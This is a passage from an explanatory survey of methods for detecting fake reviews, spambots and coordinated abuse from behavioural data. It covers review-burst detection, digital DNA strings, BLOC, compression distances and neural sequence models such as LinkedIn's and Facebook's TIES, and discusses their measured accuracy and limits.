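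They set the alarm threshold from the scores of all products over time, using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, whatever its distribution. To guarantee alarms in no more than 1 per cent of cases, the threshold has to be about ten standard deviations above the average score. After an alarm, the program checks the other signals in nearby weeks, and products with more and larger anomalies go higher on a list for people to inspect. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, warn that reacting to every anomaly in any one signal causes too many false positives. They also found that attackers can keep some signals normal, but that keeping many normal leaves little room to raise a product's rating.

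The number of positive reviews is often a better trigger for detection than the average rating, which is hard to move once a product has many reviews. To raise an average from 3.5 to 4.0, an attacker needs one new five-star review for every two existing reviews. Ye and colleagues describe a game app that had four bursts of mostly five-star reviews, exactly seven weeks apart. Their program caught all four when it used the number of positive reviews as the trigger, but only the first two when it used the average.

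Different campaigns also show up in different signals. One hair product on Flipkart got about 80 reviews in a suspicious week, mostly with three or four stars. The share of first-time reviewers did not change, but the reviewers' accounts were unusually new. Neither collection has labels showing which products were attacked, so the evidence for the method is a handful of cases like these, and there are no precision or recall figures.

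### Finding the attacked product

Kaghazgaran, Alfifi and Caverlee (2019) had better evidence in *TOmCAT* of which products were under attack. From July 2016 they monitored RapidWorkers, a website that pays people for small tasks, and found requests for fake reviews of 533 Amazon products. They then identified suspicious reviewers of those products, who wrote reviews that largely repeated one another, and added 3,467 other products with at least seven reviews from these reviewers. For comparison, they selected about 4,000 products at random.

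Most of the campaigns involved only five to ten reviews, so they were much less obvious than the kettle's 50. Some were a response to a bad review. A set of false eyelashes got a one-star review on 15 February 2018, a five-star review the next day and three more five-star reviews the day after. When the next review after a one- or two-star review gave five stars, it arrived on the same day in 71 per cent of cases for attacked products and 13 per cent for random ones.

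At some point, 78 per cent of the attacked products and 40 per cent of the random products had received seven reviews within five days, so a shop that used this rule alone would flag two in five ordinary products. The comparison is also a little unfair because the 3,467 added products had about 750 reviews each, compared with about 175 for the random ones, and a product with more reviews is more likely to get seven in five days by chance.

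The researchers trained a small neural network on the timing and order of each product's ratings. It classified 84 per cent of products correctly, compared with 69 per cent without the timing signals and about 50 per cent by guessing. It flagged 18 per cent of the random products, so in a shop where one product in 20 is under attack, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. It would be more useful for choosing which products to investigate than for removing reviews automatically.

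BIRDNEST did worse when Kaghazgaran and colleagues applied it to products instead of accounts. They suggest this is because an attacked product also has genuine reviews, which partly hide the fake ones. People were paid to write these fake reviews, but a burst of reviews from bots could look much the same.

### When the burst is genuine

On 8 March 2012, an episode of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* featured Pocket Whip, an app that makes the sound of a whip. Viewers started downloading and reviewing it the next day. Ye and colleagues' program flagged that week as anomalous because the number of reviews had jumped and the average rating had risen. They regard this as a success because it shows that the method can also find new trends. But if a platform had deleted reviews on the same basis, it would have removed those of honest customers.

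Measuring the entropy of the gaps between a product's reviews does not solve this problem, because nearly all the gaps are very short when thousands of people react to the same event. *Examples of interarrival time histograms of two real-world news events* (Kalyanam, Quezada and colleagues, 2016) shows this for tweets about Nelson Mandela in December 2013, where the gaps were heavily concentrated in the shortest bin. If 90 per cent of gaps are in one bin and 10 per cent in another, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, even if every post comes from a different person. A television programme can also prompt many people to write their first review, so the share of first-time reviewers may rise too.

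The mix of ratings is more helpful. Negative reviews of Pocket Whip also increased, though by less than positive ones, whereas the bursts for the game app were mostly five-star. The mix is still not conclusive, because a good product can legitimately get nearly all five-star reviews, and the hair product's suspicious reviews had varied ratings. A book on Flipkart is harder to explain innocently. It got 125 five-star reviews, mainly in two days, and almost all came from accounts that also gave five stars to another book by the same author.

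A shop can also compare reviews with sales. If the kettle normally sells 100 a week and gets five reviews, a half-price sale that sells 1,000 might bring in 50, perhaps a week or two later. Fifty reviews after a normal week of 100 sales would be much stranger. This check would work less well against a seller who refunds people for reviewing the kettle, because each of those reviews comes with a real purchase.

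## The order of actions written as a string

A bot can wait a random time between actions and still follow the same routine as hundreds of others run by the same operator. To find such a routine, a detector has to compare what the accounts did and in what order. In *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016) proposed writing each account's actions in order as a string, with one letter per action. They called the string digital DNA because biologists also write DNA as strings of letters and have fast programs for finding stretches that several strings share.

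The fuller version of the method, in *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), uses A for an ordinary Twitter post, C for a reply and T for a retweet, which passes on someone else's post. An account that posts twice, replies once and then retweets has the string AACT. The researchers could collect up to 3,200 tweets per account, so their longest strings have 3,200 letters.

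Other sites need different letters. For Facebook, the team suggests one letter each for comments, likes, shares and mentions, and for a shop, one for each category of product bought. A review site could use letters for searching, opening a product page and giving a rating. People outside the site could do little with this method, because they see only the published reviews, and few from each person.

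### The longest shared string

A substring is an unbroken run of letters within a string. The longest common substring of several strings is the longest run that appears in all of them. Take three accounts with eight actions each:

- ATTCATTA
- CTTCATTC
- ACATCCTA

The first two share the six-letter run TTCATT, which stands for two retweets, a reply, a post and two more retweets. The longest run that all three share is CAT, with three letters.

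For a larger group, a program finds the longest substring that at least k accounts share, for every k from 2 up to the size of the group. Plotting the substring's length against k gives a curve. In the example, the length is 6 for k = 2 and 3 for k = 3. The curve never rises as k increases, because any substring that ten accounts share, nine of them also share.

Some overlap arises by chance. Suppose two accounts each choose 3,200 times at random among three equally likely actions. A starting point in one string can be paired with a starting point in the other in about 10 million ways, and the n letters beginning at any given pair match with probability 1/3ⁿ. Since 3¹⁵ is about 14 million, the longest match will usually have around 15 letters. Real people are less random than this, but their curves still fall very quickly as k grows.

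Bots that follow the same program can share far longer strings. Cresci and colleagues studied 991 bots that promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election and found that 400 of them shared a string of 774 letters.

### Where to cut the curve

When a collection contains both bots and people, the curve tends to stay high while k is small enough for the group to contain only bots. Once k exceeds the number of similar bots, the group has to include people, and the curve drops steeply. The detector cuts the curve at this point and flags the accounts that share the long string just before the drop.

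The unsupervised version finds the drop by subtracting each point on the curve from the next:

change at k = LCS[k] − LCS[k−1]

Here LCS[k] is the length of the longest string that at least k accounts share. In the three-account example, the change at k = 3 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the program would cut there and flag the first two accounts. On real data, the researchers first smooth the curve so that small fluctuations are not mistaken for drops. If the curve has several steep drops, the program can cut at each in turn and divide the collection into several groups.

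For the supervised version, the researchers used half of the accounts to try every point on the curve as a cut, and kept the one that best separated the labelled bots from the labelled people. They then used the length of the shared string at that point as the threshold for the other accounts. They warn that a threshold learned from one collection may not suit another, a problem that the unsupervised cut avoids.

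### The test on Twitter

The main test used the 991 Rome bots, 464 bots that advertised products on Amazon, and 3,474 people, all of whom the researchers had checked by hand. Both kinds of bot had detailed profiles with stolen photographs and mixed their propaganda or advertising with harmless posts. The researchers combined each group of bots with about as many people and compared digital DNA with three earlier methods.

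One rival method, by Yang and colleagues, classified accounts one at a time using their relationships, timing and signs of automation. A second, by Miller and colleagues, grouped accounts by 126 measures, 95 of which came from the text of tweets. The third, by Ahmed and Abulaish, grouped accounts by seven measures of their retweets, hashtags, mentions and links.

| Method | Accuracy, Rome bots and people | Accuracy, Amazon bots and people |
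|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA, supervised | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Digital DNA, unsupervised | 97.6% | 92.9% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Miller and colleagues | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50.6% | 62.9% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent. On the Amazon bots, the unsupervised cut flagged no people but missed 66 bots. The supervised cut missed only 18 bots but flagged ten people. The published counts for the supervised cut add up to all 464 bots, so they seem to include the accounts that the researchers used to choose the threshold. This probably inflates the result only a little, because the threshold is the only number the method learns.

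Digital DNA only narrowly outperformed Ahmed and Abulaish's method, which also looked for groups. Yang and colleagues' method, which judged accounts individually, found just 17 per cent of the Rome bots. Cresci and colleagues take this as evidence that such bots are exceptionally hard to detect one by one, but they had trained the classifier on Yang and colleagues' older data, which contained no bots of this kind. A later classifier, described below, also judged accounts individually and did very well on what appear to be the same Rome bots.

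The choice of human accounts probably made the test easier too, because they were a random sample of Twitter users. Supporters who retweeted the candidate every day would have had strings more like those of the bots. The 991 bots were about half of all the accounts that had retweeted the candidate, and the rest presumably included some real supporters.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the bots date from around 2014, long before language models could choose an account's next action.

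### Why the method cannot judge a lone account

A longest common substring requires at least two strings, so digital DNA in this form can only show that an account resembles others. A bot with a unique routine will share little with other accounts and be classified as human. If its operator ran the same program on 500 accounts, all of them would be easy to find.

Whether an account is flagged also depends on which other accounts are in the collection. Someone who only retweets has the string TTTT…, which doesn't stand out among people with varied habits. But if the collection contains 300 others who only retweet, all 301 share a long string and the detector may flag them all.

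The method therefore works best when an analyst has already narrowed the search, for example to everyone who used a particular hashtag. Cresci and colleagues also tried it on collections of 5,000 accounts, of which 1 to 10 per cent were bots, and it worked better as the share of bots rose. Even the collections with the fewest bots contained 50 from the same family, so the test shows little about how well the method would work on a platform where many small operators run a few bots each.

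### What the letters leave out

Digital DNA discards the time, target and wording of every action, so the string TTTT could belong to an account that retweeted four recipes over a year or to one that retweeted the same politician four times in five minutes. The Rome bots all retweeted each new post by the candidate within a few minutes. This was perhaps the best evidence against them, but digital DNA discarded it.

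Because the string leaves out the wording, the letters are still all C even if a language model rewrites every reply so that no two are alike. Cresci and colleagues also tried letters for what a tweet contains, such as a link, a hashtag or a picture, which are content signals. With these letters, accuracy on the Rome bots fell from 97.6 to about 96 per cent. In the 2016 study, the content letters showed no significant difference between the Amazon bots and people, although the letters for posts, replies and retweets separated them almost perfectly.

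The method keeps the order of actions, but small changes in order can defeat it. If one bot follows the routine TTCATT and another adds a retweet in the middle, giving TTCTATT, their longest common substring falls from six letters to three. An operator who added a random action every 20 steps or so would break a shared routine of several hundred letters into short pieces.

Bots could disguise themselves more thoroughly by shuffling their actions. Cresci and colleagues put each bot's actions in random order 1,000 times and recalculated the curves. The curves fell but stayed well above those of people, because the bots performed one kind of action much more than the others. A string that is nearly all T contains long runs of T in any order. The method was therefore detecting a lopsided mix of actions as well as a shared order.

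A more careful operator could also control the mix of actions. If 500 bots each made three posts, three replies and three retweets a day, each in its own random order, their strings would match little more than random ones do, and the curve would drop as quickly as it does for people. A program that counted each account's actions per day would still easily detect the shared pattern.

Cresci and colleagues suggest looking instead for the longest common subsequence, which may skip letters as long as it keeps their order. TTCATT and TTCTATT have a common subsequence of six letters, because skipping the extra T restores the match. This looser measure also finds more similarity between unrelated accounts. Two long random strings drawn from a three-letter alphabet have a common subsequence of about 70 per cent of their length, so only the remaining 30 per cent can help distinguish bots from people.

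### Putting the gaps back

A newer system of letters, BLOC, also records the gaps between actions. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of NASA's Twitter account, which replied, posted and retweeted with long pauses between actions. BLOC writes this as p.T.r, where each dot marks a pause of more than a minute, for example. Different symbols can stand for pauses of an hour, a day or a week.

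Programs then cut the string into short "words". *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) uses overlapping words of two symbols, so p.T.r becomes "p.", ".T", "T." and ".r". Each account gets a list of numbers showing how strongly each word characterises it. An ordinary classifier can use this list to classify each account separately.

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared digital DNA and BLOC on Reddit, using 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and 99 ordinary users. Both systems used the same three letters to represent starting a thread, commenting on a thread and replying to a comment. Digital DNA compared accounts by their longest common subsequences, while BLOC added symbols for gaps of minutes, hours, days and weeks. The classifiers used only the first ten actions of each account.

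| | Precision | Recall | Average F1 for both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | 86.2% | 36.8% | 62.4% |
| BLOC, two-symbol words | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The gaps probably account for much of this difference. The Russian accounts posted again within a minute 25 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for ordinary users, and were more likely to go silent for over three days. However, the BLOC version also counted words instead of comparing accounts with one another, and counting words probably works better on strings of ten letters. Schneider and colleagues describe these accounts as trolls, meaning people who deliberately manipulate discussions, so the test measures how well the systems find an organised campaign rather than automation.

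### Compressing the string

Another way to find a routine is to compress the string, as a computer does when it makes a zip file, because repetitive strings shrink the most. A simple compressor replaces a run of the same letter with a count and the letter, so TTTTTTTTTTTT becomes 12T and shrinks from twelve characters to three. ATTCATTA becomes A2TCA2TA, which is no shorter.

Pasricha and Hayes, in *Detecting bot behaviour in social media using digital DNA compression* (2019), compressed each account's string and used the resulting statistics to classify the account. This works on a single account, without comparing it to others, but the string of a person who only retweets will compress as well as a bot's. Compression is safer as one signal among many, as in *Exploring social bots* (2024), which combines the string's size before and after compression, and the ratio of the two, with measures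 such as the longest period without activity.

Loru, Di Marco and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media*, use compression to compare accounts in pairs. If two strings have a lot in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. The normalised compression distance between strings x and y is

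NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two strings joined. Suppose x and y compress to 100 and 110 bytes. If they compress to 120 bytes together, the distance is 20/110, or 0.18. If they need 205 bytes together, it is 105/110, or 0.95, and they have almost nothing in common. The researchers link similar accounts into a network and look for unusually close groups.

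The strings used by Loru and colleagues can contain the identities of the posts an account shared, the links or the text itself instead of action letters. This restores the targets and wording that digital DNA leaves out, which matters for comments on YouTube, one of the platforms they studied. Their YouTube collection has about 3 million comments by 2.2 million users, or about 1.4 each, so there is hardly any order of actions to compare. The collection also has no labels, so it can't be used to check how many of the suspicious accounts were really bots.

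### Strings as pictures

In *From Online Behaviours to Images*, Di Paolo, Petrocchi and Spognardi (2023) turned each string into a square picture in which every letter is a pixel and each kind of action has its own shade of grey. The letters fill the square row by row, and a string of 10,000 actions makes a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. An account that keeps repeating the same action produces an almost uniform square, while a person's looks speckled. The researchers then trained a neural network designed to recognise photographs to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

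The method's accuracy was 98 per cent on 991 bots and 1,083 people from the collection that includes the Rome bots. On accounts that tweeted about company shares, it was 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in an earlier study. On TwiBot-20, a more varied collection, it was only 67 per cent, while labelling every account a bot would have achieved 56 per cent. TwiBot-20 has at most 200 tweets per account, enough for a picture of only 15 by 15 pixels, and its bots behave much more like people.

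Adding other signals, mostly from the accounts' history, raised accuracy on TwiBot-20 to 81 per cent, but that only equalled the best earlier result.

### Bots that use a language model

*Deciphering Social Behaviour* (2024) tested a variant of digital DNA on fox-8, a network of 1,140 Twitter bots whose posts came from a language model, probably ChatGPT. The method cuts the curve at its first large drop, sets aside the accounts before the drop as a "species", and repeats the process on the rest. It classifies a large species with a long shared string as bots and the species with the shortest shared strings as people. It then classifies the remaining species partly by how many single-letter changes, additions or removals would turn their shared strings into those of the bots or the people.

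On older bots, including those from Rome, the method had an F1 score of 0.96. On fox-8 and an equal number of genuine accounts, it scored 0.83, about the same as the 0.84 that earlier researchers got with a tool for recognising AI-written text. It missed only 64 bots there but wrongly flagged 387 of the 1,140 genuine accounts, a false-positive rate of 34 per cent. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose its settings by trying them on the same collections.

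Many of the errors began with the assumption behind digital DNA, that accounts that share a long string are bots. For fox-8, each letter recorded whether a tweet was plain text or contained a link or hashtag. The groups of up to about 250 accounts that shared the longest strings consisted mostly of genuine users. Their shared strings were long runs of U, the letter for a tweet with a link, because they posted one link after another. The method first treated many of these users as typical bots, and its later steps corrected only some of those mistakes.

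## Neural networks trained on action sequences

String methods score accounts by a measure that researchers chose in advance, such as the length of the longest run of actions that several accounts share. A neural network can instead learn from labelled examples which actions, orders and gaps between actions point to abuse. It is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, the network scores many labelled accounts, and after each one the training algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference between the score and the label.

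### Why counts were not enough

Older detectors mostly use features, which are numbers that engineers chose by hand, such as an account's profile views per hour. Suppose two LinkedIn members each make 20 searches and open 100 profiles in a day. The first opens a few results, reads them, answers a message and comes back. The second opens exactly five profiles after every search, four seconds apart. Daily totals can't distinguish the two. An engineer could add a feature that catches the second member's routine, but the software behind that account could then vary the number of profiles it opens, and the engineer would need another feature.

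*Deep learning to detect abusive sequences of user activity in online network*, a Microsoft patent granted in 2024 for work at its subsidiary LinkedIn, gives further reasons. Engineers usually design features for one type of abuse on one part of a site, so a social network with search, messages and invitations needs many separate detectors. Attackers also adapt quickly. Request sequences have the same form across the site, so engineers can reuse one design, although they still need labels for each type of abuse.

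*Session-Based Fraud Detection in Online E-Commerce Transactions Using Recurrent Neural Networks* describes an early use of this approach in online shopping. Its network, CLUE, uses customers' clicks to find fraudulent transactions at the Chinese shop JD.com. The paper reports more than a threefold improvement over existing fraud detection, using over eight months of the shop's data.

### LinkedIn's model

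Each request to LinkedIn's servers contains a path, such as the address of someone's profile. The patent describes how a program turns a list of paths into a score:

1. It replaces each path with a standard type, so the addresses of a million different profiles all become "profile view". Some types correspond to nothing the member sees, such as calls between LinkedIn's own servers.
2. It ranks the types by how often all members requested them in a recent period, such as the last four days, and replaces each type with its rank. If searches rank second and profile views third, a search followed by three profile views becomes 2, 3, 3, 3. A high number therefore marks a rare request.
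3. It converts each integer into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns. Requests that play similar roles get similar embeddings.
4. A convolutional layer slides along the sequence and looks for short suspicious runs, wherever they occur. A pooling layer then shortens the result by keeping the strongest match in each stretch.
5. The program adds the gaps between requests and passes everything to a recurrent network, which reads the sequence one step at a time and updates a running summary as it goes.
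6. A final layer turns the summary into a score for how likely the activity is to be abusive.

The recurrent network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. At each step, learned weights control what it drops from its summary, what it adds and what it passes on. This helps it connect a login with an odd burst of searches much later in the visit.

By 2021 LinkedIn was running such a model on its live site, according to the company's *Using deep learning to detect abusive sequences of member activity*. LinkedIn first used it to find logged-in accounts that scrape profiles (copy them automatically without permission). Some of these accounts belong to genuine members who have installed a browser extension, so LinkedIn was looking for automation rather than fake accounts.

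Labels were a problem. People can read messages and mark them as spam, but they can't easily look at a list of profile views and say whether a program made them. The patent's answer is to take labels from an isolation forest, an unsupervised method for finding unusual accounts. It picks a feature and a cut-off at random, splits the accounts into two groups, and goes on splitting until each account is alone or the program reaches a limit. An unusual account tends to end up alone after few splits. The program does this many times and calculates

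s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits for the account and c is the number one would expect for a collection of that size. For 256 accounts, c is about 10.2. An account that takes 4 splits on average scores 0.76, while one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5.

LinkedIn uses high-confidence outliers as training labels for supervised models. It checks precision by manually reviewing a random sample, and estimates recall against a set of known cases. But a recruiter who opens 400 profiles on a busy day is also an outlier, and a network trained on the forest's labels may learn its mistakes. Recall against known cases also doesn't measure how well the models detect abuse that nobody has noticed.

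The patent gives no accuracy figures. It suggests the same design would also work for spam and fake accounts, but scraping suits the design better because a scraper has to make many requests, while a bot that posts one review does not.

### How TIES works

LinkedIn's model receives each action as a standard type, which records that a member viewed a profile but not whose profile it was. At Facebook, Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020) built Temporal Interaction Embeddings (*TIES*), a model that includes who was involved.

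TIES calls the account or post under inspection the source, u. At each step the source interacts with a target, v, through an action, a, and the program may record other features, f, such as the gap since the last action. The input is a list of these groups of four:

(u, v₁, a₁, f₁), (u, v₂, a₂, f₂), …, (u, vₙ, aₙ, fₙ)

An account might like a baker's post, comment on it three seconds later and then follow a page. Others can also act on the account, so the model can treat sending a friend request and receiving one as different actions.

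To describe the source and targets, Facebook first trains embeddings on a graph, a map of the links between accounts, pages and groups. This graph has billions of members and trillions of links. The training program takes a real link, such as Ana's membership of a chess group, and makes a false one by replacing Ana or the group at random. It then adjusts the embeddings so that the real link, e, scores higher than the false link, e′, by at least a margin λ. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

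max(0, f(e′) − f(e) + λ)

where f is the score of a link. (The paper prints f(e) and f(e′) the other way round, apparently by mistake, since it says that real links should score higher.) If λ is 0.1 and the real and false links score 0.80 and 0.75, the loss is 0.05. Once the real link is at least 0.1 ahead, the loss is zero.

Accounts with similar connections end up with similar embeddings. Because friendships and memberships change slowly, these embeddings give the model a stable context for interpreting recent actions. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes another Facebook system, which relies more heavily on features taken from an account's neighbours.

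TIES next joins the numbers describing each interaction end to end into one list, a step called concatenation. For example, if the source's embedding is (0.2, 0.7), the target's is (0.9, 0.1), the action's is (0.4) and the rescaled gap is 0.03, the interaction becomes (0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.03). Real embeddings are much longer. The model learns the action embeddings during training, starting from random values, so a like can have one embedding in a detector for fake accounts and a different one in a detector for misinformation.

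A sequence encoder then reads the interactions. The researchers tried three kinds:

- The recurrent encoder is an LSTM that reads the sequence in both directions. It can connect distant actions, but it is slow because each step has to wait for the one before.
- The convolutional encoder looks for patterns within short stretches. With three layers that each span five positions, as in the test on fake accounts, each output covers 13 consecutive interactions.
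- The order-blind encoder, called DeepSet, processes each interaction separately and adds up the results. Since a sum is the same in any order, it can't tell which action came first. It is the fastest of the three to run.

An attention layer gives more weight to the interactions that matter most for the task, and engineers can inspect these weights to see which part of a sequence influenced the score. Pooling, for example by taking an average, reduces the sequence to a single embedding, z. A further small network converts z into a score. For a detector of abusive accounts, this can be a probability p, and the loss for one account is

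−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for an abusive account and 0 for a benign one. If the model gives an abusive account a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most. When only a fifth of the training accounts are fake, each fake one has to count four times as much to balance the two groups.

### The test on fake engagement

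Noorshams and colleagues tested TIES on 2.5 million Facebook accounts, of which 20 per cent were fake. The sequences contained 44 types of action, such as liking posts, following pages and sending messages. Facebook already had a classifier for this task, which used more than 1,000 hand-made features, including account details and activity statistics.

The researchers trained TIES on 2 million accounts. They used another 250,000 to train a simple formula that combined its score with the existing classifier's, and kept the last 250,000 for testing. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing would give about 0.2 because a fifth of the accounts were fake. The paper reports only how much the area differed from the existing classifier's.

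| Encoder | TIES alone | TIES with the existing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | −0.052 | +0.011 |
| Convolutional | −0.057 | +0.009 |
| Order-blind | −0.086 | +0.006 |

All three versions did worse than the hand-made features when used alone, so the case for TIES is that it adds information the existing classifier lacks.

The order-blind encoder received the same actions, targets and gaps as the recurrent one, but its area under the curve was 0.034 smaller. This difference is only a rough estimate of what order contributes, because the encoders differ in other ways. Shuffling the actions before giving them to the recurrent encoder would have been a cleaner test. The order-blind encoder still provided about half of the combined gain, so order was not the only new information. The convolutional encoder came close to the recurrent one, which suggests that most of the useful order lies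 within short stretches of actions. For a platform that scores billions of accounts, the time saved by the convolutional encoder may justify its slightly lower accuracy.

A gain of 0.011 means precision rises by about 1.1 percentage points, averaged over all levels of recall. For every 100,000 accounts flagged, roughly 1,100 fewer would be flagged wrongly. The benefit at Facebook's real threshold could be larger or smaller, and the test contained a higher share of fake accounts than the 4 to 5 per cent that Meta later estimated among daily users. Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020), in *Leveraging online social interactions for enhancing integrity at Facebook*, report that the company had nevertheless put TIES features into its live systems.

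The gain from adding TIES depended heavily on what information the existing classifier already used. A second test used TIES to detect posts containing misinformation from how people reacted to them, while the existing model used only the posts' words and images. Adding the recurrent version raised the area by 0.047, over four times the gain for fake engagement. In a third test, on advertisers who failed to pay, the existing model already had thousands of features, and adding TIES raised the area by only 0.006 to 0.009, depending on the encoder. A platform that already has good activity counts should therefore expect a much smaller gain from a sequence model than a platform that has relied on content signals.

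### Models pre-trained on behaviour

TIES needed a label for each of its 2 million training accounts. Newer models need fewer labels because they are first pre-trained on unlabelled logs, often by predicting each person's next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Engineers then train them further on a smaller labelled collection, or give their embeddings to another detector. Most of these models are transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, and use attention throughout.

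*General-Purpose User Modeling with Behavioral Logs* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early action-sequence model that Snapchat's owner developed for a social platform. The study used two weeks of activity by 766,170 American users, with 577 types of action. In pre-training, the network was trained to fill in hidden actions and to recognise when two sequences came from the same person. A small classifier then used the network's embeddings of each user's latest 128 actions to predict which accounts other people would report, with an AUC of 0.89. The test set was balanced, so this result is weak evidence of precision on the live service, and people report accounts for many reasons besides automation.

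Payment companies have published larger tests. *PANTHER* (2025) describes a model at WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service. The model learned from 5.3 billion transactions by 38 million users and predicts a customer's next payment. A fraud detector then takes into account how much the real payment differs from the prediction. In a live comparison, the share of fraud found among the riskiest 0.1 per cent of transactions rose by 38.6 per cent. This is a relative gain, so if the old system had found 20 per cent of fraud there, the new one would find about 28 per cent.

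A later WeChat Pay model analyses behaviour and text together. *SeqLLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop registered as a clothes seller that sells jade through live video. A complaint about a payment code sent in private chat proves little alone, as do the shop's payments. The complaint is much more convincing when the payments cluster at night and come from elderly buyers in many provinces.

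The researchers took an existing language model and added special tokens for behaviour, such as one for "Thursday, midnight" and one for "200 to 500 yuan". They first taught the model to translate these tokens into words, then to answer questions about several payments, and then to continue sequences from about 20 million merchants. Finally, they trained it on 4.06 million merchants with labels. To see what each kind of evidence contributed, they compared three versions and measured how many of the highest-scoring merchants were truly risky:

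| Merchants with the highest scores | Behaviour only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9.0% | 23.0% | 32.6% |
| Top 0.1% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 79.2% |
| Top 0.01% | 70.0% | 88.0% | 97.0% |

Behaviour alone was clearly weaker than text alone, which suggests that behavioural signals cannot simply replace content, but adding them to text helped a lot. The 97 per cent figure applies to only about 100 merchants a day, or 0.01 per cent of the roughly 990,000 in the test.

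SeqLLM ran for three months alongside the company's existing language model, which read only text. Of the merchants SeqLLM flagged, 97.5 per cent were judged risky, compared with 92.0 per cent of those the existing model flagged. Giving the existing model the same payments written out as ordinary text lowered its precision to 83.0 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the input, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens for up to 1,000 payments. The company's other risk systems supplied some of the verdicts on which merchants were risky, so the precision figures partly measure agreement with those systems.

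WeChat Pay also gave SeqLLM's embeddings to a separate fraud detector, and precision among the top 0.01 per cent of cases rose by 26.8 percentage points. The company withholds the absolute figures, so the rise could have been from 20 to 47 per cent or from 70 to 97 per cent.

Results at Booking.com were more modest. *SOHET* (De Vries, Radha and de Jong, 2026) looked for fraud among businesses that offer accommodation, using 17 types of event that included reservations, payments and reviews. Pre-training the model to predict the type, time and content of the next event raised average precision from 0.452 to 0.464. Average precision is close to the area that Facebook measured, and the gain of 0.012 is almost the same size as the one from TIES, though the data are very different. Pre-training can also do harm, as when a rival model's average precision fell from 0.427 to 0.417 after its training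 became numerically unstable.

Google applies a similar model to advertisers. Rajagopalan, Golestaneh and colleagues (2026) report in *ALF* that it cut false positives by 90 per cent while keeping precision at 99.8 per cent. The model combines behaviour with text, images and video, so this result does not show how much behaviour contributed. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRAGMA* similar models with up to a billion weights at the financial company Revolut, which uses them for fraud detection among other tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *PinFM* one with more than 20 billion weights at Pinterest, but it was not built to fight abuse.

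None of these tests measured how well a model finds bots that post reviews or comments. Payment fraud is easier to label for training because victims complain and money goes missing, whereas a shopper who buys a poor product after reading fake reviews may never suspect them.

### Where sequence models fail

A new account gives a sequence model little data. Grace Tang and James Verbus of LinkedIn said in a talk that Facebook (2019) summarised that a single fake account often gives almost no signal before its owner uses it for abuse. The graph embeddings in TIES don't help much either if the account has no friends yet. A platform can still analyse the page views that lead up to a first review, but the review may be public by the time the pattern is clear.

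Classifiers can sometimes work well with short histories. In their study of Russian accounts on Reddit, Schneider and colleagues also tried a classifier based on how often each user took each action in a given situation. Using only the first three actions, it achieved an average F1 of 91.4 per cent across the two classes, compared with 74.2 per cent for a classifier based on text. The best behavioural method reached 94.9 per cent with full histories. But all 99 Russian accounts came from one organisation, and many began by starting several threads in quick succession. New users seldom do this, so an account that began with a few replies would be harder to detect.

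When LinkedIn redesigns its site, a new button may create a type of request that wasn't in the model's training data. A redesign can also change the numbers that stand for existing requests, because these are ranked by frequency. If profile views became more common than searches, for example, 2 would mean a profile view and 3 a search. A network trained on the old ranks would misinterpret ordinary visits unless LinkedIn retrained it or also gave it each request's type, as one version in the patent does.

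How a model represents events affects how well it handles rare or new ones. PANTHER uses one token for each combination of payment channel, amount, type of merchant and risk level. Of about 2 million combinations, it keeps the 60,000 most common, which cover over 96 per cent of past transactions, and replaces the rest with a single "unknown" token. However, a fraudster may produce one of the rare combinations. SeqLLM gives each field its own token, so it can represent a new combination of familiar values, but a new payment channel would still need a new token. Shops constantly face this problem because their products change, and Brüel Gabrielsson (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, notes that modern systems therefore tend to describe an item by its text, category and price instead of a fixed identity number.

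New types of attack are even harder to detect, because a supervised model learns from abuse already identified. WeChat Pay waits 30 days for evidence before it settles a merchant's label, so a new scheme could run for weeks before the model learns from it. Small variations on an old scheme may matter less. When Schneider and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of actions at random, the average F1 of their simplest behavioural method fell only from 94.4 to 93.4 per cent, and with 40 per cent replaced it was still 90.9 per cent. Digital DNA is much more fragile, since one extra action can break a shared string. However, random changes are a mild test, because an attacker who could try different routines against the detector would keep the ones that evaded it.

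A model that predicts normal behaviour might detect a new attack without labels, because the actions would depart from its predictions. It might also flag a genuine customer who goes on holiday or buys for a new baby, for the same reason. An isolation forest, by contrast, can miss a large attack. If an operator runs 50,000 accounts with the same new routine, the accounts can form a dense group that takes many splits to break up, so each one may look ordinary.

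## Groups of accounts that act together

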